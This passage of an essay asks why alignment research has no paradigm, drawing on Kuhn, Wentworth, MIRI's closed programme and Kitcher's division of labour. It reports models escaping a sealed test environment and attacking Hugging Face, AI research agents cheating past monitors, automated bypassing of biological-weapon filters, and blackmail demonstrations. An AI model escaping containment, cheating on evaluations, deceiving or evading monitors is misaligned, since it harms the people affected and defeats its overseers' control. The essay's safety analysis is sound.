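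The Franklin Institute's committee had similarly turned an urgent question about boiler explosions into one that an experiment could answer. The alignment experiment shows that such training can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't establish what happened in the actual incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause and acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

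The short forecast also affected Anthropic's long-range projects. In May the company postponed the target date for the first phase of an ambitious security project from 15 May to 30 September, because it expected ordinary improvements to do more good over the following months. It also doubted that fully isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI may exist. The company thus weighed both urgency and tractability. By October it considered the first phase broadly complete.

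In the same October update, Anthropic retired its alignment goal in its current form while it considers which goals would work better. Part of that goal was a review of training data, which found nothing that existing checks had missed. The roadmap still has target dates for security, safeguards and policy, but its only promise on alignment is to keep the published description of Claude's intended character up to date. It is much easier to set a date for a job when people can describe what finishing it would look like.

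OpenAI reorganised its safety staff before its incident became public. On 11 July, Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The reason reported in Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026) was "streamlining", which is neither urgency nor tractability. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

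Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that after the attack OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools, and later let work resume case by case. It also paused some training for two weeks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the reason was urgency. In a post that SmarterX quotes, he wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment.

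OpenAI separately slowed work on a new model, Astra, because of its hacking ability. Astra had no part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). While many Astra workloads remained paused, OpenAI prioritized those for safety and alignment.

The incidents added to calls for slower development across the industry. But most of the work the two companies announced was containment and monitoring, which makes a misaligned system less dangerous without making it aligned.

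### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Hobbhahn's plan relies on AI systems to do much of the alignment research, and Anthropic has begun to test whether they can. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked how alignment could keep up when AI models were already helping to develop their successors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed in August with a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

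Both urgency and tractability motivated the study. Anthropic says that automating alignment research will help safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Chen and colleagues chose their particular problems because public benchmarks already measured them, people are slow to repeatedly propose and test methods, and an objective score makes it safer to leave the work to a machine.

They picked ten failures:

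- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, they chose a small open model that still had plenty of room to improve. The experiment then ran like this:

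1. Four AI agents surveyed published research on the failure.
2. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result.
3. Another AI system read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.
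5. The agents read one another's results on a shared leaderboard and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's result on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement it achieves, or (new score − old score)/(1 − old score). Raising a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 achieves half the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

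The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap on the ten failures. For every failure, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, which the experimenters then implemented and scored in the same way. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

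The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents made about 150 attempts on a failure. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The best of many noisy scores is also too high. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the best would still score about 8 points above the average.

The most striking figures also compare different things. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. The agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to Anthropic.

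The experimenters rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check used so few test questions that it would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell under the best method for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check could rule out a collapse, but it could not show that the models were as capable as before.

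The agents mostly refined known methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique already in the literature. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. When the experimenters required more novel methods for two kinds of failure, the scores matched or beat the earlier ones. But in a separate audit by simulated conversation, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents' work was close to what Kuhn calls normal science, because they had established techniques to extend and an agreed test of success.

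The monitors confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), and none of these produced a method that the study reported. In 26 of the 39, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. The monitors might have missed a system that tried harder to hide its cheating.

The study also tested a setup closer to Hobbhahn's plan, in which one AI system aligns a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training, and it could choose only the training data. Its best attempt scored 65% on simulated conversations covering all ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The two models were nearly equal in general capability, with 156 and 158 points on a common index, so the result is little evidence of how well this would work with a much larger difference in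 capability.

Anthropic reports a similar result for finding ways past the filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. An automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, while the human contest had taken weeks to months. In this task too, anyone can tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only when a system works for days at a time, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer than 30 minutes. The researchers worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

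## Whether the deadline keeps alignment without a paradigm

Anthropic's automated researchers worked on failures that a program could score. Some critics within alignment research think that human researchers also prefer such problems, and that this preference is why the field has no adequate paradigm. Others think the field went wrong earlier, when leading figures spent years on theories that nobody could check.

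### Two opposite complaints

Kuhn thought that people who choose urgent problems often lack the tools to solve them. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes much the same complaint about Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most human intellectual work.) The author respects Christiano's earlier ideas but calls his later research an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". Nearly all progress in deep learning, the technique behind current AI, has come from experiments, often from crude tricks, and the author expects alignment to progress in the same way.

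Theorists have an excuse, because people who worry mainly about future AI systems may have only theory to work with. In *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, Shimi illustrates this by asking how a doctor would cure a disease that doesn't exist yet, with no way to collect data on it or try out drugs.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent theorist, makes the opposite complaint. He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because he can see there. He had hoped the field would acquire a paradigm and speed up, but now calls that hope "basically dead". In his view, a paradigm of sorts has begun to form, but around easy problems rather than those humanity must solve to survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar charge in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He wrote that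 nearly everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that the field could not recognise real progress.

One of Wentworth's two explanations is selection. He imagines Alice, a newcomer who spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows even when it could fool every instrument people use to check. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems. He gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

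Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easy problems. After six months, 5% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones have something to show, and funders renew only those people's grants. That leaves two or three people on hard problems and 40 on easy ones, so about 94% of those still funded work on easy problems, although nobody has asked which problems matter more.

His other explanation is psychological. Someone who glimpses the hard part of a problem and sees no way to begin will turn to something easier within seconds and justify it afterwards. He thinks people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics PhD are less prone to this because they can borrow tools from other subjects. This explanation is harder to assess, since almost any defence of easier work can count as one of the justifications. Several readers objected to it for roughly that reason.

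Like the natural scientists Kuhn praised, Bob has chosen a problem he has reason to think he can solve and left alone one he can't. Kuhn would not have criticised Alice either, because dropping a problem that resists every available tool is how a mature community keeps making rapid progress. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could be the right ones even if his selection story is true.

### Whether solvable problems can miss the aim

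Physicists who solve a problem within their paradigm almost always advance their aim, which is to extend that paradigm. Coulomb's measurements mattered to other electricians because they shared a theory they could use to interpret the numbers. Alignment researchers want a result outside their own field, namely that very capable systems do what people intend. They could solve many problems about current chatbots, with solutions the whole field accepts, and find that none of them works on a system that can hide its intentions.

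In his replies to readers, Wentworth proposes testing this by asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant once somebody had solved the rest of the problem and several other things had changed along the way. He thinks four popular lines of research fail the test, including scalable oversight and deliberately building misaligned models to study them. The test is reasonable, but applying it means predicting what the rest of the solution will look like, and researchers without a paradigm disagree about that. One sympathetic reader complained that Wentworth and his allies keep repeating their general objection without showing how it applies to the details of particular papers.

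The researcher Leo Gao replied by pointing to the history of AI. Scholars of language long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that made no progress on real understanding. By Gao's estimate, at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference contribute nothing towards AGI, yet the field has moved alarmingly fast. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone noticed the paper that showed how performance improves with scale. Gao concluded that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like work on its core.

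This is good evidence that experts can be wrong to dismiss easy work. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because people who built language models could see whether each new one performed better than the last. Alignment researchers on the wrong track may not get such a clear sign.

Others defend the choice of solvable problems more directly. One later reviewer of Wentworth's post says that much of what he describes is correct prioritisation by tractability. Another reader suspects that stubbornness has done as much harm as the streetlight effect, since theorists disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are, and Christiano once answered Yudkowsky's list with 27 disagreements. If most theorists are wrong about which problem is central, those who refuse to change problems will spend years on the wrong one.

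A different reviewer of the post likes Wentworth's diagnosis but doubts that researchers should treat alignment as one big problem. This reviewer thinks people with good judgement can do excellent work by following their curiosity towards a deep understanding of AI systems. Kuhn would probably have agreed, but someone who expects a catastrophe within five years may not be able to accept this view.

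Wentworth concedes that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as he expects. Another critic of the field thinks that researchers working as they did in 2024 would eventually solve alignment by moving from one solvable problem to the next, but that it would take far too long. Both accept that this kind of work can lead to a paradigm, but they expect the paradigm to arrive after the AI systems it was meant for.

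### Developers, funders and governments as judges

Kuhn also thought that scientists work faster when only colleagues judge them. Alignment researchers answer to AI companies, donors, referees at machine learning conferences and, increasingly, officials and voters. Few of them agree on what a solution would be.

Wentworth illustrates the influence of developers with a made-up chief executive called Sam, who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. One adviser says alignment is extremely difficult and rules out racing. Another has a theory that, read generously, might allow it. Sam adopts a simplified version of that theory, which lets him continue. The parable proves nothing about any real company, but it describes what Kuhn feared from outside authority, that somebody with power would choose between two schools for a reason neither would accept as scientific.

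Another critic on a forum thinks work useful to developers crowds out other alignment research. He compares alignment with the space race, in which landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon took much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Researchers have used interpretability tests to help design a faster replacement for a standard component of language models. Training chatbots to be helpful, which began partly as alignment research, also helped make them popular. The critic suspects that salaries and prestige steer idealistic people towards work that companies would have wanted anyway.

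A method's usefulness to a company is not in itself a reason to doubt it. An alignment method protects people only if developers adopt it, and they are more likely to adopt one that improves their product. Commercial influence is a more serious concern as an explanation for why some problems are neglected. Theoretical work on agents has almost disappeared from the conferences, and commercial money may be part of the reason. But such work was never likely to impress machine learning referees, and many researchers left theory because they thought it had failed. The conference figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

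Someone developing new concepts may have nothing to show for years, which from outside looks the same as making no progress. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* notes that this makes it hard for donors to choose such people and to defend their grants. Another says that junior researchers concentrate on producing papers for longer than they should, partly because short grants require visible results. A supporter of the MATS training programme wants some of its graduates to have one or two years to explore without the pressure of a six-month grant.

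Governments and the public tend to respond to demonstrations. An experiment in which a model blackmails somebody can alarm a minister who would never read a proof. Wentworth thinks such work has political value but little scientific value. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth admires, agrees that frightening demonstrations are not deep science, but he calls Wentworth's blanket dismissals silly and thinks the demonstrations probably influence policy more. A researcher can reasonably want that influence, but the version of an experiment that persuades a minister may not be the one that tells colleagues most about why the model misbehaved.

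Navaie wants researchers to document safety claims so that more outsiders, including independent reviewers, funders, oversight bodies and affected communities, can inspect and contest them. Of the ten alignment papers he sampled, nine discussed their own limitations in substance, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results and only one met his standard for disclosure. He proposes levels of disclosure, because some findings are dangerous to publish and others are commercial secrets. He expects an organisation that adopted his rules on its own to be at a disadvantage, so funders and conferences may have to push for them.

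Kuhn's reasoning suggests that these additional judges would slow research down, but keeping them out is also risky. One commenter cites the economist Robin Hanson's distinction between people who want to be on record as right when the outcome arrives and people who want to agree with whatever is popular now. The second group does better when feedback is late or an organisation doesn't suffer from its mistakes. Natural scientists can safely shut out the public because failed experiments reveal their mistakes fairly soon. If alignment researchers shut everyone out, fashion within the field might decide what counts as good work.

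### How a first paradigm might form

Wentworth has advised people in preparadigmatic fields to spend a lot of effort explaining their concepts, tools and plans, since others do not share them. He sees this as a necessary step towards a paradigm. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks the advice rests on a misunderstanding of Kuhn. He argues that a paradigm forms when somebody produces a result that everyone finds impressive, which shows that some part of that person's approach is right, and not when schools talk until they agree on an average of their views.

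Kwa therefore recommends finding a problem that the rival schools all consider important and working on it with one's own methods. He distinguishes five clusters of researchers, including one around Christiano and another around Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Kwa is closer to Kuhn, since Franklin won over the other electricians with a result, not by discussing fundamentals. But Kwa's approach needs a problem all the clusters recognise and a solution they would all accept. A method that reliably caught current models lying might impress four of the clusters, while Soares's colleagues could say it reveals nothing about a system clever enough to defeat it. Explanation would then have some use, because researchers would have to discuss in advance what result would change their minds.

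Kwa's route also fits a deadline fairly well, because researchers worried about the same future event have a reason to list the same problems.

Some people think that the field should not hurry to agree. In another forum post, Shimi observes that a reader can place a paper in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, by the type of result it proves. To place a post on alignment, he usually has to look at the author's name. He nevertheless opposes making alignment into a single paradigm, and considers two ways of doing it:

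- Researchers could build a paradigm around one basic idea, such as agency, and hope that understanding it would make alignment easy. Shimi replies that a field's original paradigm seldom suits the questions people later care about most, and that moving to a better one takes decades at least. With perhaps little time left, he would not stake everything on one idea.
- They could fix their assumptions about what future AI will be like and what good behaviour means, and do all their work within them. That would give them well-defined problems, but he thinks nobody knows enough yet to choose the assumptions.

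Shimi suggests keeping several answers to each of these questions and stating which ones a proposed solution relies on. In the discussion, a reader warned more bluntly that pushing a young and confused field towards a paradigm brings in bad assumptions unnoticed and draws attention away from what matters. The same reader pointed out that Shimi's scheme would also make the field somewhat more paradigmatic, and Shimi agreed.

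Detailed plans carry a similar risk. Vaintrob, in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, objects to calls for a complete plan for surviving AGI, because people still know very little about what it will look like or how it will be misaligned. He thinks writing the whole plan now can produce a streetlight effect, since it commits researchers to the future they happened to imagine.

The deadline could therefore keep alignment preparadigmatic for reasons that have little to do with insulation. Kuhn thought a community could replace a failed paradigm over about a generation. Researchers who expect to have five years would not have time to replace a wrong one, so they may sensibly pursue several approaches. But they don't entirely control whether the field converges. If somebody produced a result as persuasive as Franklin's, most of the field would probably follow it, whatever anyone had said about diversity.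 The warning against converging too early applies more to a company or large donor that could use money to make one approach dominant before its results justified that.

### Other reasons for the lack of a paradigm

Alignment research might have no paradigm even without a deadline. The field is small and young, and more than half of its members in 2025 had probably joined within about three years. Researchers who studied electricity before Franklin had no paradigm either, and they faced no deadline. No paradigm formed when alignment research began in the early 2000s, though there was much less reason than now to expect very capable AI within a few years. That is weak evidence, since only a handful of people were working on the subject.

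The systems that alignment researchers study also change, whereas a Leyden jar behaved in 1780 as it had in 1750. Early alignment theorists worked before anyone knew that neural networks would become the dominant approach to AI, and one of their critics holds that the networks' success in the mid-2010s undermined many of the early analogies and simplifying assumptions. Yudkowsky argues that some of the worst problems, such as a system that pretends to be aligned, may not appear until a system is already dangerous. If so, even a model solution for today's systems might not remain one for long.

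Secrecy also slows progress. Companies keep much of what they know private, and researchers everywhere tend not to publish failures. One commenter on Wentworth's post recalls that cognitive neuroscientists wasted much effort repeating studies that others had tried without result and never reported.

Many of the basic concepts in alignment research are unclear, and that can hold up even a field with no deadline. MIRI uses the example of infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not say what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Nearly two centuries later, Georg Cantor and others supplied clear concepts that let an ordinary student avoid the confusion. MIRI's researchers think that terms like "intelligence" and "optimisation" need similar clarification, which they call deconfusion.

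Besides the deadline, the most important explanation for alignment's lack of a paradigm is probably the lack of second chances. Yudkowsky thinks that either a time limit or the need to succeed on the first attempt would alone make it terribly hard to align a very capable system, but that people would manage it with a century and unlimited attempts. The lack of attempts seems to be a bigger obstacle to forming a paradigm than the lack of time, because even with unlimited time, researchers could not show rival schools that a method works on a system too dangerous to test.

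It is difficult to measure how much the deadline contributes to alignment's lack of a paradigm because the deadline doesn't vary independently of the other causes. Fast progress in AI shortens the time available and replaces the systems that people study. It also encourages secrecy, since companies compete and some alignment researchers fear that their own insights would speed up AI.

A long halt in AI development would not separate these causes either. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that existing models already show enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers for decades. A halt would let researchers study that behaviour without a rush, but it would also mean that, for the first time, the systems they studied stayed the same. If a paradigm then emerged, nobody would know which of the two changes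 had caused it.

### The closed research programme at MIRI

Within alignment research, MIRI comes closest to being an insulated group. For years it worked on theories of agents and decisions that few outsiders understood, though it relied on donors. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* describes one appeal in which MIRI sought at least $750,000 and counted on new donors, since some regular ones were giving less than usual.

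In 2017 MIRI began looking for entirely new foundations for AI that would let people understand a system's reasoning from the start, instead of having to interpret a trained neural network afterwards. It kept most of this work private, and explained why in an update shared as *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018). One reason was that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI's staff had noticed that researchers who feared this held back from having ideas, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms where everyone had promised to keep the conversation private.

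Another reason is close to Kuhn's. MIRI's leaders had found that imagining how outsiders would receive a piece of work takes surprising effort. They told researchers to worry less about a wide audience or making ideas persuasive, and to follow the directions they found most compelling. They added that people in the early stages of a science have often worked alone, perhaps because it is easier to develop a new way of seeing something without constantly translating it into the current language.

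The programme lasted less than four years. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares, then its executive director, wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. The deadline was part of his reason for stopping. He argued that if work goes slowly enough, researchers do better to give it up and look for something with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems.

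Lack of money does not seem to have been the problem. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, about two-thirds of the support that MIRI reported for the year, and MIRI was confident enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. Some staff tried to rescue the 2017 work, and others continued with public research on agency. MIRI later turned mainly to policy and public outreach. In response to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a reader made an argument that many people found natural, that AI development has to slow down if alignment research cannot go faster.

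Kuhn described scientists who are insulated from the public but write constantly for colleagues, whereas MIRI shut out most colleagues as well. One reader of the 2018 update, who was planning a dissertation on a related subject, worried about spending it on insights MIRI already had. Another commenter later blamed MIRI for an echo chamber and for engaging too little with earlier research. Even the great solitary scientists were less cut off. According to a reader of Wentworth's post, Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, though some were certainly personal.

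MIRI also felt urgency. It said it wanted to take "a straight shot at the core research problems" because it thought too many others were busy with outreach. It chose its problems for their importance, and its leaders did not claim to have good reason to expect success. By Kuhn's standards, it was protected from outside judges but lacked the shared standards and solvable problems that make such protection useful.

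The case therefore shows that freedom from a lay audience and several million dollars a year do not guarantee a first paradigm. It does not show that such freedom is useless, because nobody ran the same programme in the open. It also does not show that the deadline caused the failure, since none of Soares's three explanations depends on one, though the deadline determined when MIRI stopped. One commenter says Einstein took about ten years to get from his first idea of special relativity to the theory, and someone as worried as Soares might have told him to change subject after four. But most programmes that produce little in four years will not produce a comparable theory in ten.

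Kwa, who did research with MIRI, came to prefer more concrete problems. He cited neuroscientists who told him that a scanner able to measure individual neurons would revolutionise their field, which suggests that tools can matter more than concepts. A reply to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* grants that his choice made sense for him but defends investment in early conceptual work.

### Problem choice and outside judges compared

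Most newer alignment researchers work on problems they can make progress on, so the argument that urgency drives people to problems beyond their tools doesn't describe most of the field now. It fits MIRI's closed programme, and perhaps some of Christiano's theory. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it would work in much the same way if it had 20 years. The deadline mainly cuts short slow projects and makes their distant benefits worth less. It probably makes a paradigm built on new theory less likely to appear in time. It may make one built on experiments with current models more likely, though that paradigm could be about the wrong systems.

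The case that outside judges hold the field back is somewhat stronger. Developers and donors reward visible results, and researchers who want to stay employed have to produce them. But short grants and commercial interests would have this effect even without a deadline. The deadline adds to it mainly by giving more outsiders a reason to care. Shutting outsiders out would help only if alignment researchers could already agree on what a good result is, and at present they mostly can't.

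## How to divide researchers between urgent and slow problems

A field could insulate some researchers from deadlines while the rest work on whatever people need soonest. Someone would then have to decide which problems deserve that protection and how many people to put on them.

### Criteria for choosing a problem

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, expected science to demand more money than society could spare. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, Weinberg (1964) wanted a scale of values for choosing between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography. Specialists apply his internal criteria, which are whether a field is ripe for progress and whether its scientists are competent. His external criteria concern why anybody should want the results. They are technological merit, social merit and scientific merit, which is roughly how much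 a field helps neighbouring sciences. The physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria when he debated the scheme with Weinberg in *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964).

Kuhn's insulated scientists choose problems mostly by internal criteria, such as ripeness. Alignment research scores very high on social merit and much lower on ripeness. Weinberg's list doesn't specify how much social merit makes up for a lack of ripeness, so officials could agree on every score and still disagree about the budget.

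Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, combined both considerations by counting a problem as important only if someone had "a reasonable attack" on it. His examples of problems that fail this test, in *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), the transcript of a 1986 talk, are time travel, teleportation and antigravity. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, although success would have brought a Nobel Prize and any amount of money. By that rule, aligning a system far more capable than people may not be an important problem yet.

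Hamming thought researchers should remember such problems. He said the best scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea offers a way to attack one. Waiting this way takes little effort, but the idea may come too late for somebody with a deadline. In preparadigmatic fields, some people look for a way to attack a problem by picking a question that would be easy if they understood the subject. They try to answer it mainly to find out what they are missing.

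Hamming was also suspicious of other people's deadlines. A military man once demanded a computation by Friday, and Hamming's boss made Hamming put aside exploratory work to do it. Hamming delivered the answer late on Friday afternoon and had his boss watch the man leave the building without it. On Monday the man admitted he had not come in over the weekend. After that, the boss let Hamming set his own deadlines.

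Hamming did not recommend isolation. He noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done in the short run, but ten years later were working on slightly the wrong problems. He admitted he couldn't prove the closed doors were the cause.

Open Philanthropy and other donors who support alignment research often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. A common version multiplies three ratios to estimate what one more person would achieve:

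good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% solved ÷ % increase in people) × (% increase in people ÷ extra person)

Suppose solving 1% of a problem is worth 10 units, and increasing the number of people working on it by 1% would solve another 0.1% of it. If 50 people work on it, one more is a 2% increase and adds 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units. If 500 people work on it, one more adds 0.2 units.

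The formula does not account for a deadline, but a user can add one by multiplying the result by the chance that a solution would arrive in time. The formula also applies to only one person's choice at a time. If a hundred people do the same calculation on the same day, they will all choose the same neglected problem, and it will then have a hundred people working on it.

### Why a community does better when it spreads out

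Philip Kitcher worked on this difficulty in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), before he developed his ideal of well-ordered science, and he credits Kuhn with raising it. Kuhn thought Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to defend the phlogiston theory of burning for as long as he did. Kitcher replies that chemistry was no worse off because a few people gave the old theory every last chance. Similarly, a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift even after geophysicists in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Geologists now accept that continents move.

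Kitcher illustrates the general point with an invented story about chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everybody agrees that an individual has a better chance with the photographs, so every chemist uses them. "They are still working on the problem", Kitcher writes, because in this case only model-building would have worked.

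In the simplest version of his mathematics, a method with n people on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the most the method could offer with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra effort. With N people in all, and assuming that only one of the methods can succeed, the community's chance is highest when the better method gets

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

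Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the chance of success is at most 60% with the photographs and 30% with the models. The best plan puts 57 people on the photographs and 43 on the models, and has an 83% chance of success. If everyone uses the photographs, the chance is about 60%, because the last 43 people add very little to a method that already has 57.

Vain scientists may do better than high-minded ones in this situation. Kitcher supposes that each chemist wants only to win a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some will then leave the crowded method for the one with fewer rivals. With the numbers above, they stop moving when 72 are using photographs and 28 are using models, which gives the community an 81% chance of success.

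Later philosophers have changed the model. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, favour a mixture of mavericks and followers in many areas of research, because in their simulations the mavericks prompt the followers to produce more. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division comes about partly through institutions inside and outside science, not only through self-interest.

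Institutions matter a lot in alignment research because its rewards differ from those in Kitcher's example. His chemists gain by joining a neglected method because a success there would be recognised at once and the credit shared among few people. An alignment researcher who leaves a popular subject has fewer rivals but also fewer employers, and must show funders something within months. Like Polanyi, Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Where rival schools disagree about what counts as correct, a researcher who succeeds alone may get no credit.

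Kitcher's argument for dividing researchers can fail under a deadline. In a second model, a community must choose between two theories and can divide the work to find out which one is true. He shows that dividing is better unless a true theory has little chance of overcoming its problems or acting immediately is very valuable. Suppose the theories have a 55% and a 45% chance of being true, and a true theory given enough people has a 50% chance of overcoming its problems. Dividing is then worthwhile if settling the dispute is worth more than a fifth of what everyone would have gained by working on the true theory from the start. If a late answer is worth almost nothing, everybody should work on the likelier theory.

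### What it costs to change people's direction

A funder who wants to divide researchers differently between problems has to get some of them to change topics. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how much this costs in medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets aside two or three million dollars at a time for narrow subjects such as paediatric brain tumours. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) describes two tests of whether this money changes what people study.

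The first test compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

In the second test, Myers compared the money in each competition with how similar its topic was to scientists' earlier work and whether they applied. From this he estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to make a 30% change in subject, which is much more than common NIH grants provide. The figure comes from a model of who applies, and no funder has tested it by offering individual scientists $4 million to change subject.

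Researchers' similarity to the topic affected applications far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder will therefore usually do better to look for people whose work is already close to the problem, as the UK government's Alignment Project did, than to pay specialists in distant fields to switch.

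Myers (2020) reports in *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for their extra cost.

Alignment researchers are probably easier to redirect than the scientists Myers studied, many of whom had trained for a decade and equipped a laboratory for one subject. Newcomers who have not yet specialised have less to give up. Keeping people on a slow problem may be harder than getting them to start, since even the NIH's targeted grants lost their influence after four or five years.

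Longer grants might help with that. MIT Technology Review's *Measure for Measure* (2010) describes a comparison of scientists on ordinary NIH grants with Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, who had five years of support, two more years if the institute ended their funding, and encouragement to take risks. The Hughes investigators were more likely to produce breakthroughs. However, the institute chooses people it considers outstanding, so it is difficult to separate the effect of their freedom from that of their talent.

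### An invented example of dividing a field

The numbers in this example are invented and only show how the considerations fit together. Suppose a field divides its people between quick work, which is useful whatever happens, and slow work, which takes six years and is worthless if powerful AI arrives sooner. Let x be the share of people on slow work, and q the chance that powerful AI is at least six years away.

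Quick work is worth 0.10 units times the square root of its share of the people. Slow work is worth 0.50 units times the square root of x, but only if there is time to finish it. The square root means that four times as many people produce twice as much, so the early researchers on a problem achieve more than the later ones. The expected total is

V = 0.10√(1 − x) + 0.50q√x

At the best split, moving one more person in either direction gains nothing. An extra person on quick work adds in proportion to 0.05/√(1 − x), and an extra person on slow work in proportion to 0.25q/√x. Setting the two equal gives

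x/(1 − x) = (5q)²

| Chance of having six years (q) | Best share on slow work | Value at the best split | Value if everyone does quick work | Value if everyone does slow work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.224 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

Somebody who thinks there is only a 10% chance of having six years (q = 0.1) should still want a fifth of the field to do slow work. At those odds, a field that did only slow work would achieve half as much on average as one that did only quick work, but the first people on a neglected problem achieve a lot. If 2% of the field is doing slow work, an extra person there adds about 3.5 times as much as an extra person on quick work.

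### Changing the assumptions

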